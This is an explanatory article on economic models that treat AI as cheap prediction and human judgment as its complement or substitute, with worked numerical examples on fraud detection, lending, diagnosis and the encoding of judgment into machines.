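# Prediction versus judgment in economic models of AI decision-making

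## What prediction and judgment mean in these models

Prediction and judgment are the two inputs to a decision in a family of economic models by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto. Prediction gives the probability of each state of the world, and judgment gives the value of each action in each state. The models treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a fall in the cost of prediction and assign judgment to humans. The economists use this division of labour to derive claims about which human skills gain value as AI improves, which tasks firms automate, and who in effect controls a decision once a machine supplies the forecast. The division is open to doubt because machines may learn to judge, and because people may give up control of a decision while keeping the right to make it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) discussed both possibilities at the outset,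 in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*.

### The decision problem

The formal starting point is a textbook choice under uncertainty, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, set out as follows. A decision-maker picks one action, x, from a set of possible actions, X. What the action is worth depends on the state, θ, which is a fact that matters to the decision and that the decision-maker does not know when choosing. The payoff function, u(x, θ), gives the value of action x when the state is θ. Before any news arrives the decision-maker holds a probability distribution over states, F(θ). A signal s, such as the output of a fraud detector, turns this into an updated distribution, F(θ|s). The decision-maker then solves

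max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ|s).

If there are finitely many states, the integral is a weighted sum. For each action, the decision-maker multiplies the payoff in every state by the probability of that state given the signal, then adds up the products. The decision-maker then chooses the action with the largest total.

Prediction means using information one has to produce information one lacks. The 2018 working paper gives two examples: forecasting tomorrow's weather from past weather, and labelling a new image using images that are already labelled. The term therefore includes classification, and it applies to facts about the present as well as the future. Within the decision problem, prediction only moves the decision-maker from F(θ) to F(θ|s) and does not affect u.

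Standard decision theory takes u as known. Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia University, writes in his *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019) that almost all economists make this assumption, as do computer scientists and decision scientists, and he calls it highly unrealistic. Agrawal and colleagues drop the assumption. In their model, a human has to work out u(x, θ), at a cost, for each pair of action and state, and they call this process judgment. The word therefore has a much narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, where it covers wisdom, tact and good sense generally.

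The cost is time. In the chapter's baseline model there is a safe action with a known payoff S and a risky action that pays either R or r in any given state, with R > S > r. The decision-maker does not know which of the two it will be, and can find out only by thinking about that state. One period of thought succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the decision-maker may try again in the next period, but by then a discount factor δ, a number below one, has shrunk the value of whatever the decision brings. Adding up the chances of success in the first period, the second, the third and so on gives a geometric series, and the upshot is that thinking a question through to the end multiplies the expected payoff by

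λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ).

Suppose δ is 0.9. For an easy question, with λ at 0.5, the multiplier is about 0.91, so the delay from thinking reduces the value of the decision by about a tenth. For a hard question, with λ at 0.1, the multiplier is about 0.53, so delay reduces the value by nearly half. A decision-maker facing the hard question may reasonably take the safe action without thinking about it first.

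### The card payment

The authors' example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. The payment is either honest or fraudulent, so there are two states and two actions, which give four payoffs. If the bank knew the state, it would simply approve an honest payment and refuse a fraudulent one. Under uncertainty, it also has to know how bad it would be to refuse an honest payment or approve a fraudulent one.

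The chapter leaves the example in words, but a line of algebra turns it into a rule. Measure everything as a loss relative to the correct decision. Approving a fraud costs c, and refusing an honest customer costs g. Let p be the probability of fraud that the machine reports, and assume that it is a calibrated probability, meaning that among all payments scored at 10 per cent, one in ten turns out to be fraudulent. Approving then has an expected loss of pc, and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − p)g. The bank should approve when pc < (1 − p)g, which rearranges to

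p < g / (g + c).

Let a missed fraud cost 100. If turning away an honest customer costs 5, the cut-off is 5/105, or 4.8 per cent. If it costs 20, the cut-off is 20/120, or 16.7 per cent. Now let the machine report a 10 per cent chance of fraud:

| Loss from refusing an honest customer | Cut-off | Expected loss if the bank approves | Expected loss if it refuses | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
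| 5 | 4.8% | 10 | 4.5 | Refuse |
| 20 | 16.7% | 10 | 18 | Approve |

Both rows have the same prediction but opposite decisions. Two banks could buy the same fraud detector, trust it equally, and treat the same customer differently without either making an error. But under either value of g, a bank would approve a payment scored at 0.1 per cent and decline one scored at 95 per cent. The decision depends on what the bank thinks an insulted customer is worth only when the score falls between the two cut-offs.

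That figure is also hard to estimate. The loss from a fraud is mostly the sum stolen, but the loss from a wrongful refusal depends on whether the customer ignores it, complains or moves to another bank, perhaps years later. Prat finds the example convincing precisely because this long-term cost is so hard to know.

A radiology example has the same structure but more states. Agrawal and colleagues imagine a machine reporting that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real. Someone must then decide whether to perform an invasive examination. That decision requires valuing six payoffs, for examining and not examining in each of the three states, and the machine's report contains none of them. The chapter leaves open whether a radiologist, another physician later in the process or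 someone in a new occupation should supply them. The theory treats judgment as a task that need not stay with the profession that now performs it.

### Where the distinction comes from

The separation of beliefs from desires is much older than these models. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage showed that a person whose choices among uncertain prospects satisfy certain consistency axioms chooses as if weighting the utility of each consequence by the probability of the state that leads to it. Probability and utility are separate in this account, so one can change while the other stays fixed. Herbert Simon had already divided the premises of any decision in an organisation into factual and value premises in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), where he argued that evidence can test only the factual ones.

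Judgment in the Toronto models does not exactly match either scheme. In Savage's scheme, an act produces a consequence in each state, and the person then values that consequence. The utility function u(x, θ) combines these two steps. To work out g, the bank has to learn how many customers leave after a wrongful refusal and decide how much it minds losing them or embarrassing them in a shop. Simon would have called the first of these a factual question. Prat describes the missing knowledge as a sense of how actions and states combine to create outcomes, which is also largely factual.

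His second example has the same mixture. University admissions offices can train an algorithm on past students and predict an applicant's grades fairly well. They cannot learn from the prediction how admitting people with high grades affects the university in the long run, which depends on whether its graduates turn out inspiring, successful and ethical. That is partly a question about what happens to graduates and partly about what a university is for. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb put both under judgment, and they assume outright that finding payoffs "is not a prediction problem". The assumption is safer for the question of what a university is for than for the question of what happens to graduates, and this difference matters for whether machines can learn judgment.

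The chapter cites Simon's later work on employment contracts, but neither his book nor Savage's. It instead acknowledges a debt to Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's *Thinking Ahead* (2005), which models a person for whom thinking is slow. She first chooses whether to invest in a project. One of two states then follows, and she must choose between a safe action with a known return and a risky one whose return may be high or low. She can find out which through a thought experiment that takes time and may fail. Because thinking is slow, she does not plan fully for every contingency. She thinks first about the decisions that seem most important and leaves the others until they arise, if they ever do.

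Bolton and Faure-Grimaud developed their model with contracts in mind, responding to the economist Oliver Hart, who traced many gaps in contracts to people's inability "to think very carefully about the utility consequences of their actions". Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb kept the model's safe and risky actions, its two states and the slow discovery of payoffs, but dropped the investment stage. They also assumed that a decision-maker who does not reflect takes the safe action, rather than the risky one as in the older model. To represent AI, they added a machine that may reveal the state before the decision-maker starts thinking.

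### The book, the papers and their two assumptions

The framework reached most readers through *Prediction Machines*, the three economists' 2018 book for managers. Goldfarb later summarized it as three ideas in *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks, and How AI is Reshaping Economics*, an interview on the economics podcast Justified Posteriors. The first is that AI is a drop in the cost of prediction. The second is that when something becomes cheap, people find unexpected uses for it, as they did for cheap arithmetic in photography and music. The third is that cheap prediction raises the value of its complements, the inputs people use with it, especially data and judgment.

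The technical papers around the book define judgment in different ways. *Human Judgment and AI Pricing* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) calls it "the discovery of payoffs from action/state pairs" and lets people acquire it through experience. In the chapter's baseline model, people exercise judgment only by thinking, and they lose what they learn as soon as the decision is over. In the working paper, people start with rough estimates of the payoffs, and judgment is the ability to notice a hidden opportunity that makes the risky action better than it looked or a hidden cost that makes it worse. Agrawal and colleagues also say there that people exercise judgment when nobody can describe the objective well enough to code it. This fits poorly with the chapter, where someone who knows the best action in each state can program that judgment into a machine in advance. All three accounts involve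 the costly discovery of payoffs, which is what "judgment" means from here on.

The framework rests on two assumptions about technology. The first is that recent AI is prediction technology. Agrawal and colleagues contrast machine learning, which works from examples, with the AI of the 1960s and 1970s, in which experts wrote rules for a program to follow. They do not count the older approach as prediction. People can't write down how they recognise faces, but a program given enough named photographs can predict which name goes with a new one. Agrawal has since extended the argument to newer systems. In the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI* (2024), a podcast interview, he described driving and translation as problems that engineers had recast as prediction, and ChatGPT as a predictor of the next best word. Goldfarb concedes that he did not foresee how quickly language and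 computer code would become prediction problems.

This is still a good account of what the software computes, but it supports the division of labour less firmly than it seems to. In the decision problem, prediction means assigning a probability to each state, F(θ|s), whereas a language model predicts the next word in a text. When a language model drafts a reply to an angry customer, the words it predicts may already contain a recommended action and a view of what the customer's goodwill is worth. The difficulty also existed in 2018. The chapter counts reinforcement learning among the tools of prediction, but a reinforcement learning program chooses actions, learning by trial which ones earn a reward, and the judgment lies in the reward that somebody specified beforehand.

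The other assumption is that only humans can judge. Agrawal and colleagues base it on the state of AI in 2017 and 2018, and hedge it accordingly. They write that, beyond some rudimentary experimentation in closed environments, an AI has "no current way" to impute a human's utility function. The working paper calls judgment uniquely human "at the moment". *AI advances to put greater value on human judgment* (2017) reported on a *Harvard Business Review* article in which Agrawal and colleagues expected humans to be needed for judgment "especially in the near term".

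The assumption also matters less to the mathematics than to the interpretation. Nothing in λ or δ requires the thinker to be a person. According to a footnote, judgment is restricted to humans to the extent that readers take the results as a statement about humans' comparative advantage. If a machine could discover payoffs, the results on how prediction and judgment interact would still hold, but a rise in the value of judgment would not necessarily mean a rise in the value of people.

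The analysis of control draws on a different line of economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. They show how a principal, the party whose interests the decision should serve, can keep formal authority but lose real authority by rubber-stamping the proposals of a better-informed employee. Agrawal and colleagues replace the employee with a machine, so a human who has the right to decide but is inattentive leaves real authority with the machine's prediction.

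## When better prediction makes human judgment more or less valuable

Cheaper prediction makes human judgment more valuable only if the two are complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of additional amounts of the other. If they are substitutes, more of one lowers that value, so a bank with a better fraud detector has less reason to pay for better judgment. *Prediction Machines* presents judgment as a complement to prediction, but in the formal models the answer depends on how fast people can judge and on what they would have done without the machine.

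### How the speed of judgment matters

Suppose that in the baseline model of *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the safe action yields S = 10 and the risky action yields either R = 14 or r = 0. There are two states, A and B, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In each state, the risky action yields R with probability v = 0.5, independently of the other state. Without a prediction or any thinking, the decision-maker expects 7 from the risky action, so she takes the safe 10.

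She can improve on this by thinking about one state at a time, but doing so causes delay. The delay multiplier, λ̂ (lambda-hat), is λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ), which equals 1 for a person who judges instantly.

A prediction alone doesn't help the decision maker. Agrawal and colleagues assume that it reveals the state perfectly, but in either state she still expects 7 from the risky action, so she takes the safe one. If she also thinks, the prediction lets her think only about the state it reveals. Half the time she discovers that the risky action pays 14, and half the time she takes the safe action, which pays 10. Her average payoff is 12, which delay reduces to 12λ̂. This is more than 10 when λ̂ is above 10/12, or 0.833.

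Thinking without a prediction is less rewarding, because she has to consider states that may never occur. Suppose she thinks about state A and finds that the risky action pays 14 there. She could take it at once, for an expected 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 7 = 11.2. Or she could also think about state B, and take the risk only if it pays in both states, because a risk that pays only in state A is worth 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, less than the safe action. Stopping after state A gives 10.6λ̂ overall. Continuing gives 6λ̂² + 5λ̂, where the squared term comes from the two rounds of delay. Continuing beats the safe action's 10 when λ̂ is above about 0.940, a slightly lower threshold than for stopping.

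| Judgment quality λ̂ | Best payoff without a prediction | Best payoff with a perfect prediction | Value of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 10.00 | 10.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.94 | 10.00 | 11.28 | 1.28 |
| 0.97 | 10.50 | 11.64 | 1.14 |
| 1.00 | 11.00 | 12.00 | 1.00 |

Below 0.833, nobody judges, with or without a machine, and the prediction is worth nothing. Between 0.833 and 0.940, people judge only after receiving a prediction, so better judgment makes the prediction more valuable and the two are complements. Above 0.940, people would judge even without a prediction. The prediction saves them from thinking about a second state, but that saving is worth less the faster they think, so prediction and judgment become substitutes. Agrawal and colleagues prove the general version in Proposition 2 of the chapter, where the machine delivers a prediction with probability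 e and otherwise delivers nothing.

In the abstract, Agrawal and colleagues describe prediction and judgment as "complements as long as judgment is not too difficult". This description includes the lower limit on λ̂, 0.833 in the example, but omits the upper one. Proposition 2 has only an upper limit, with prediction and judgment being complements when λ̂ is below a cut-off and substitutes when it is above. They are therefore substitutes when judgment is easiest, which is where someone who knew only the abstract would most expect them to be complements.

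The band between the limits is fairly wide in terms of time. If each period of delay reduces the payoff by 10 per cent, a λ̂ of 0.833 corresponds to a question that takes three periods to think through on average, and a λ̂ of 0.940 to one that takes about 1.6. Prediction and judgment are complements for questions in between. The upper limit depends on how much the decision-maker already knows. If state A has a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.6, she can judge state A alone and act on that, and the upper limit rises to 0.992. Prediction and judgment are then complements for everyone who finds thinking worthwhile, except people who judge almost instantly.

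Even above the cut-off, prediction and judgment are substitutes only in the sense that better prediction lowers the value of a further improvement in judgment. Compared with someone who cannot judge at all and always takes the safe 10, a person whose λ̂ is 0.97 adds 0.50 to the payoff without a prediction and 1.64 with a perfect one, more than three times as much. An even faster person, with a λ̂ of 1, would add another 0.50 without the prediction but only 0.36 with it. A firm in this position would still want a person to judge, but would pay a smaller premium for an exceptional one.

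Prediction and judgment act as substitutes when judgment can reveal that one action is best in every state. In the example, a fast thinker without a prediction gains only when she finds that the risky action is better in both states, and then a prediction wouldn't change her choice. Agrawal and colleagues find the same effect in *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*. A customer who has learned from experience that one action is always best has little use for predictions, which limits what a seller can charge for them. Such actions should be rarer when there are many possible states, so Agrawal and colleagues consider prediction and judgment more naturally complements in complex settings.

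### From proposing risks to vetoing them

The baseline model treats judgment as a single skill. In the 2018 working paper *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal and colleagues treat spotting hidden opportunities and spotting hidden costs as separate skills. The risky action yields R in a good state and r in an equally likely bad state. The good state has a ρ/2 chance of containing an opportunity that adds Δ to R and the same chance of containing a cost that subtracts Δ.

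If R stays at 14, S at 10 and r at 0, and Δ is 8 and ρ is 0.4, each kind of surprise has a probability of 0.2. Without a prediction, the risky action is worth 7, so the decision-maker takes the safe 10. Discovering a hidden cost would not change that choice. Discovering a hidden opportunity raises the good payoff to 22 and the value of the risky action to 11, so she switches and gains 1. Since this happens with probability 0.2, always discovering hidden opportunities is worth 0.2.

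A perfect prediction reverses which discoveries are valuable. The decision-maker takes the safe action when the predicted state is bad and the risky one when it is good, expecting the risky action to pay 14. She would still take it if she discovered that it would pay 22, but if she discovers a hidden cost that cuts the payoff to 6, she gains 4 by switching to the safe action. The good state occurs half the time and contains a hidden cost in a fifth of those cases, so always spotting hidden costs is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.4.

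As prediction goes from absent to perfect, the value of spotting opportunities falls from 0.2 to 0, while the value of spotting costs rises from 0 to 0.4. For example, a bank might turn down applicants with no credit history. Before it has a scoring model, a loan officer adds value by arguing for the exceptional applicant, perhaps a small firm that would bring the bank much larger business later. Once a good model picks out the applicants who will repay, the bank lends to them without her help. She can still add value by stopping an approved loan for a reason unrelated to repayment, such as a borrower whose trade would embarrass the bank.

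Agrawal and colleagues compare this with the "bad news principle" in Ben Bernanke's 1983 work on irreversible investment. A firm that can postpone an investment benefits from waiting only if it might learn something that would make it abandon the project, because good news would not change its plan.

Agrawal and colleagues show that when somebody is equally good at both, their judgment complements prediction only if S − r is more than twice R − S, that is, if the possible loss from the risk is more than twice the possible gain. In the example, the loss is 10 and the gain is 4, so the combined value of the two skills rises from 0.2 without a prediction to 0.4 with a perfect one. If R is 16 instead of 14, the gain is 6 and the loss is less than twice as large, so the combined value falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

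The move towards vetoing also depends on the paper's assumption that people choose the safe action when they have no prediction. Suppose R is 24 and Δ is 16, with everything else unchanged. The risky action is then worth 12 without a prediction, so people take it by default. Spotting a hidden cost is worth 1.2 without the machine and only 0.2 with it, because the machine's predictions lead people to avoid the risky action in every bad state, where much of the damage used to happen. Spotting opportunities is worth nothing in either case. The result therefore fits a cautious lender or a hospital that treats only on firm evidence, but in a business that usually takes the risk, prediction replaces some of the caution that people used to supply.

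Prediction alone is also much more valuable in the working paper than in the chapter. In the chapter, a person who knows the state but not the payoffs gains nothing. In the working paper, her rough estimates of the payoffs are good enough to act on, so perfect prediction alone raises her expected payoff from 10 to 12. Adding perfect judgment raises it by at most another 0.4. How much judgment matters compared with prediction therefore depends heavily on how much people know about the payoffs before they deliberate, which the models take as given.

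### Frequent predictions or accurate ones

Designers can often choose between a prediction machine that answers most of the time and one that answers rarely but is usually right. Agrawal and colleagues also interpret frequency as how often a person can understand the prediction. In that case, a simple model that people can follow may be less reliable than an opaque one. Under either interpretation, the best design depends on who will use it, but the two papers differ on how.

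Agrawal and colleagues state in the chapter's introduction and conclusion that better judgment makes accuracy more valuable relative to frequency. The published version does not contain the derivation, but Prat's comment gives the same result. The worked example shows why the result is plausible. A person with a λ̂ of 0.94 loses 1.28 when the machine makes no prediction, while someone who judges instantly loses only 1.00, because she can work out the payoffs in both states herself. A wrong prediction still hurts her, because she then works out the payoff for a state that does not occur.

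The working paper reaches the opposite conclusion, that people who are better at spotting hidden costs should have a machine that predicts more often and less reliably. Agrawal and colleagues reason that judgment partly protects these people from unreliable predictions, because a person who finds a hidden cost goes back to the safe action. They prove this result only when R − r, the difference between the good and bad payoffs, is no greater than Δ, the size of a surprise. When R − r is larger than Δ, they find no clear direction, and the example falls in this range, with an R − r of 14 and a Δ of 8.

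The results differ because judgment has a different role in each model. In the chapter, a person relies on her own judgment when the machine makes no prediction, so a missing prediction does less harm if she is skilled. In the working paper, she checks the machine's recommendation to take a risk, so her skill reduces the harm from a wrong recommendation. A hospital buying a diagnostic system would want to know which of these its doctors will be doing. If they can diagnose well unaided, the hospital has a reason to prefer a system that makes a recommendation only when its confidence is high. If their main strength is noticing why a recommended treatment would be wrong for a particular patient, the hospital can tolerate a system that makes recommendations more often.

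### What organisations should reward

If judgment becomes more important as prediction gets cheaper, organisations have a reason to change what they pay people for. Prat examines this using an earlier model by Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole, in which an organisation chooses a mission and evaluates its leaders against it. A simple mission with one measure gives leaders a strong incentive to work hard, though the measure may be only loosely related to what the organisation wants. A broad, fuzzy mission is closer to the real objective but motivates them less.

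In Prat's admissions example, the university could judge its head of admissions by the grades of the students it admits. That is close to a pure prediction problem, and her performance is easy to assess. The university could instead judge her by its long-term academic reputation, which is closer to what it cares about. But her work would then be hard to evaluate, and she would have little reason to adopt better prediction technology. Prat suggests, as "one possible lesson", that cheaper AI favours the broader mission. Moral hazard is the danger that people neglect work nobody can observe. As machines take over prediction, more of that danger lies in judgment, so the organisation should reward judgment rather than prediction.

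Prat bases his case on Proposition 2, which he reads as showing that prediction and judgment are complements under reasonable assumptions. That result has an upper limit, but his argument can still hold where the two are substitutes. An employer worried about moral hazard cares how much it loses if the employee doesn't think at all, and in the baseline model better prediction increases that loss even when the two are substitutes. For the person with a λ̂ of 0.97, the loss rose from 0.50 to 1.64. The argument is weaker for people whose talent is finding hidden opportunities, because better prediction lowers the value of their effort.

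Agrawal and colleagues reach a similar view by considering employment contracts. If a firm could specify in a contract what an employee should do in every situation, it could program a machine to do the same. People are therefore left with the judgment that objective performance measures fail to capture. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that better prediction will favour subjective evaluation and relational contracts, which are informal understandings that hold because both sides want the relationship to continue.

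Vetoes are especially hard to reward. When the loan officer stops a loan that the model approved, nobody finds out what the bank would have earned or lost on it. Paying her according to the losses on completed loans encourages her to veto too many, while paying her by the volume of lending encourages her to veto too few. Subjective evaluation may be the best the employer can do, but it requires a superior who can recognise good judgment, and that superior lacks the same evidence.

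Prat also points out that cheap prediction can make judgment harder. Fraudsters learn to evade a new detector, and university applicants, helped by consultants, study the admissions criteria and adapt to them. The organisation then has to judge how people will respond to its prediction technology, without data on responses that have not happened yet. In terms of the baseline model, this lowers λ̂. If a prediction system provokes enough adaptation, thinking about some decisions could stop being worthwhile.

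### The 2025 revision

In much professional work, people draft something, find a fault and try again, which a single choice between two actions describes poorly. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models this process. The title comes from Steve Jobs's phrase for the computer, and the model covers both computers and AI under the term "cognitive tools".

The work proceeds in rounds. At the start of each round a worker notices an opening for improvement with probability γ, and if she notices none, the work ends. If she does notice one, she puts in effort at a cost c, and the attempt succeeds with a probability p that depends on her effort, her implementation skill and the quality of her tool. With probability α she then knows how to turn the success into something of value, which is worth B. The expected value of the whole task is

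Γ × (pαB − c),

where Γ is the expected number of openings, with later ones discounted. If γ is the same in every round, Γ equals γ / (1 − δγ). Agrawal and colleagues call γ opportunity judgment and α payoff judgment. They identify payoff judgment with the judgment of their earlier papers.

A tool makes success more likely for a given amount of effort, or makes that effort easier, and reduces the benefit of a little more effort. People with better tools therefore work less hard in each round but produce more value overall. Implementation skill becomes less important under fairly mild conditions, because the tool supplies much of what the skill used to.

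Opportunity judgment, by contrast, always complements the tool, because a designer who notices more openings has more occasions to use it. Suppose software raises the net value of a round from 0.64 to 0.84 for each of two designers, and δ is 0.9. A designer who notices an opening half the time has a Γ of 0.91 and gains 0.18 from the software. One who notices an opening 80 per cent of the time has a Γ of 2.86 and gains 0.57.

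Whether better prediction makes payoff judgment more valuable depends on the circumstances. Agrawal and colleagues use the example of a physician who must diagnose a patient and then find a treatment. Suppose a correct treatment is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −5, and an AI system raises diagnostic accuracy from 70 to 90 per cent. Ignoring effort, the value of treating a patient rises from 5.5 to 8.5. A physician who can identify a treatment for 90 per cent of diagnoses gains 2.7 per patient from the system, while one who can do so for 30 per cent gains 0.9, so payoff judgment and the system are complements in this example.

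But a tool may also lead people to put in so little effort that they succeed less often than before. Suppose it saves effort worth 2.5 a round but lowers the success rate from 0.8 to 0.7, and a success is again worth 10. Suppose also, for simplicity, that effort doesn't vary between people. Someone who can always use a success loses 1 from the extra failures, for a net gain of 1.5. Someone who can use only half of them loses 0.5, for a net gain of 2. The better judge benefits less because she loses more from the extra failures. Agrawal and colleagues prove that payoff judgment complements the tool only if people succeed more often with it than without it, and they note that the 2019 chapter had already raised the possibility of substitution.

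The 2018 working paper and the 2025 model appear to contradict each other because they use "opportunity" differently. In the working paper, a hidden opportunity is an unexpected benefit of an action already under consideration. Discovering it is useful only if it changes the choice, and better prediction makes that less likely. A loan officer's ability to see unusual promise in one applicant, for example, loses value as scoring models improve. In the 2025 model, an opportunity is a reason to start or continue working, and without one the worker never uses the tool. An editor who senses that a chapter needs rewriting has opportunity judgment in this sense.

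Evidence that separates these skills is scarce, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. They cite a 2024 experiment by Roldán-Monés that gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility, rhetoric and refutation. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as implementation and the other qualities as judgment. The pattern fits their model, but they assigned the labels after the fact, and a well-phrased refutation could easily count as implementation.

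Agrawal and colleagues use the same distinction to forecast how AI will affect inequality. In a version of the model with specific formulas, a worker with half the implementation skill of another gets twice the boost from a tool in each round. If workers differ enough in implementation skill compared with opportunity judgment, early tools narrow earnings gaps. Further improvement eventually widens the gaps again, because workers who see more opportunities gain more from every advance. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that most workplace studies of AI, in which the least experienced workers gain the most, may have captured the narrowing phase. Those results would be the same whether or not the gaps later widened.

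### When AI also does the implementation

In the limiting case of the 2025 model, the tool does all the implementation and human effort falls to zero. Implementation skill is then worthless, because in the model it only makes effort more productive. Opportunity judgment becomes more valuable, since each opening now leads to an improvement at little cost. Payoff judgment, which is knowing what to do with a success, becomes more valuable if the AI succeeds more often than the person used to. If the AI costs less but fails more often, payoff judgment loses some of its value, even though no machine can exercise it.

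These conclusions assume that γ and α stay fixed when the tool improves. Opportunity judgment "always" complements the tool because the formula multiplies Γ by the net value of a round, and the tool affects only that net value. The complementarity holds for tools that carry out work, but it is not guaranteed for tools that decide what work to do next. Agrawal and colleagues themselves write that generative AI provides aspects of both types of judgment, and a system that suggests the next improvement supplies γ. In the design example, software that leaves γ unchanged widens the gap between the two designers from 1.25 to 1.64. If it also prompted the weaker designer often enough to bring her up to 80 per cent, the gap would vanish.

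In the chapter's baseline model, choosing an action and carrying it out are the same step. Proposition 2 therefore still holds if a machine executes the decision, provided that it waits for the person to finish thinking. However, waiting may reduce the payoff more when everything else happens at machine speed. Consider someone with an even chance of settling a question in each period. If the payoff loses 10 per cent of its value with each period of delay, her λ̂ is 0.91 and she judges whenever she has a prediction. At 20 per cent, λ̂ is 0.833 and she is indifferent between judging and taking the safe action. At 30 per cent, it is 0.77 and she takes the safe action without thinking, although she is as good a judge as before and the prediction is still perfect.

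## How human judgment is written into machines

A firm can work out the best action in advance and store it in the machine, which avoids waiting for someone to think. The stored result is encoded judgment, a rule or learned objective that decides cases without anyone weighing them individually. Each kind of case decided this way leaves people with less to judge. The division of labour in which machines predict and people judge can therefore last only if new cases that need judgment appear as fast as firms encode the old ones.

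### A model with many states

Near the end of *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal and colleagues suppose that there are N possible states and that a machine can identify m of them when they occur. If any other state occurs, the prediction shows only that it is one of the remaining N − m. For k of the m identifiable states, somebody already knows the best action and has programmed it into the machine. People judge which action to take in the other m − k. The authors assume that deliberation is not worth the time in the states the machine cannot tell apart, so the decision-maker takes the safe action.

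If all states are equally likely, the expected payoff is

V = [kH + (m − k)λ̂H + (N − m)S] / N,

where H is the average payoff to someone who knows the state and has worked out the best action in it. With the payoffs of the earlier example (14 or 0 for the risky action, 10 for the safe one), H is 12. A person whose λ̂ is 0.9 loses a tenth of that to delay and gets 10.8. The table takes N as 100, and its last column gives the gain from a faster thinker, whose λ̂ is 0.95.

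| Encoded states, k | Identifiable states, m | States that people judge | Expected payoff | Gain from a faster thinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 30 | 10.64 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 | 10.88 | 0.36 |
| 60 | 80 | 20 | 11.36 | 0.12 |

When prediction improves, the number of states that people judge doubles, and so does the value of thinking faster. When the firm then encodes 40 more states, people judge only 20, fewer than at the start. Each step raises the payoff, so a firm will take both if it can.

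Encoding a state avoids the loss from delay, which is 1.2 each time the state occurs. The saving is larger where people are slow. If λ̂ is 0.85, a human decision is worth only 10.2 and encoding saves 1.8. Firms therefore gain most from encoding the judgments that people find hardest, though these also take the most effort to work out the first time. The saving also grows with frequency, from 1.2 a year for a state that occurs once to 120 for one that occurs a hundred times.

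Agrawal and colleagues use how often a state occurs to guess whether a machine or a person will handle it. Machines handle common states because someone has learned the best action in them. Machines may also handle the rarest states, because nobody knows anything better than a default action, which a machine can apply. People handle the states in between. This goes against the view of Daron Acemoglu, Pascual Restrepo and other economists that people's advantage lies in the most complex tasks.

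The model takes k and m as given, and Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained how encoding happens. They do suggest that a rise in m may later produce a rise in k, because once people start judging newly predictable states, a firm can study what they do and program it. This requires people to remember what they have learned, which the baseline model rules out.

The same numbers affect whether a firm does a task itself or buys it from a supplier. A contract can specify what to do in the encoded states and in the default ones, but not in those that need judgment. In the chapter's derivation, a larger m raises the returns to bringing the work in-house and a larger k lowers them. The passage's closing summary reverses these effects, apparently by mistake. The derivation fits the evidence that Agrawal and colleagues cite there better than the summary does. That evidence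 is a 2009 study in which Silke Forbes and Mara Lederman found that airlines were more likely to own their regional partners where bad weather complicated scheduling.

### Writing the rule down

In the oldest way of encoding judgment, a person specifies either the best action for every state or the payoffs from which a program can calculate it. The machine then acts without delay and the same way every time. Agrawal and colleagues explain self-driving vehicles in these terms, saying that it is fairly easy to describe what a car should do in each situation and that the hard part was predicting which situation the car was in.

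The bank's cut-off for card payments is a rule of this kind. If the bank programs the machine with the 4.8 per cent cut-off from the earlier example, the machine will refuse some payments by long-standing customers that the bank would have approved if it had counted the cost of losing those customers. The rule applies a judgment that somebody made about a different customer. The bank could add a second cut-off for long-standing customers, but only after noticing the problem.

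Agrawal and colleagues compare programming with writing contracts, and borrow the economist Jean Tirole's distinction between contingencies that are foreseeable and those that somebody has foreseen. The parties to a contract could foresee a rise in the price of oil, for example, but may not think of it. A clause about a contingency is useless if nobody can tell when it has occurred, so better prediction makes it worthwhile to plan for more contingencies, but someone still has to do the planning.

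Language models accept much looser instructions than a program does, so a firm might hope to state its objective in general terms and let the model decide individual cases. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) tested a similar approach in *Welfare-Opaque Income*. They ran five AI models 4,500 times on choices about how much a simulated worker should work, varying the worker's income profile, the tax schedule and the instructed objective. When each option listed weekly hours, after-tax income, unmet need, fatigue and a score combining them, models told to serve the worker faithfully chose the highest-scoring option in essentially every run. When the researchers gave the objective as a formula instead, the models agreed with the intended ranking much less, and when they gave only the attributes of each option, the models hardly agreed with it at all.

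A displayed score leaves nothing to judge, because someone has already calculated u(x, θ) for every option. Providing the formula is the more realistic test, because a firm that could score every option in advance would not need a flexible system. But the failures with the formula may have been arithmetic errors, which a calculator would fix. Zhang and colleagues treat specifying an objective and computing it as separate requirements. The result for bare attributes reflects less badly on the models than it seems to, because a person given the same list could not have guessed the designers' weights either.

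### Learning from what people do

Much judgment is hard to write down. In the 2018 working paper, Agrawal and colleagues associate it with intuition and with drawing analogies for unfamiliar situations. But a machine doesn't need a description if it has enough examples. They point out in the conclusion that whenever a person overrides a recommendation, the override becomes data. If a loan officer keeps blocking loans to firms in one trade, the machine can learn to stop recommending them without any information about her reasons, and prediction then replaces judgment in those cases.

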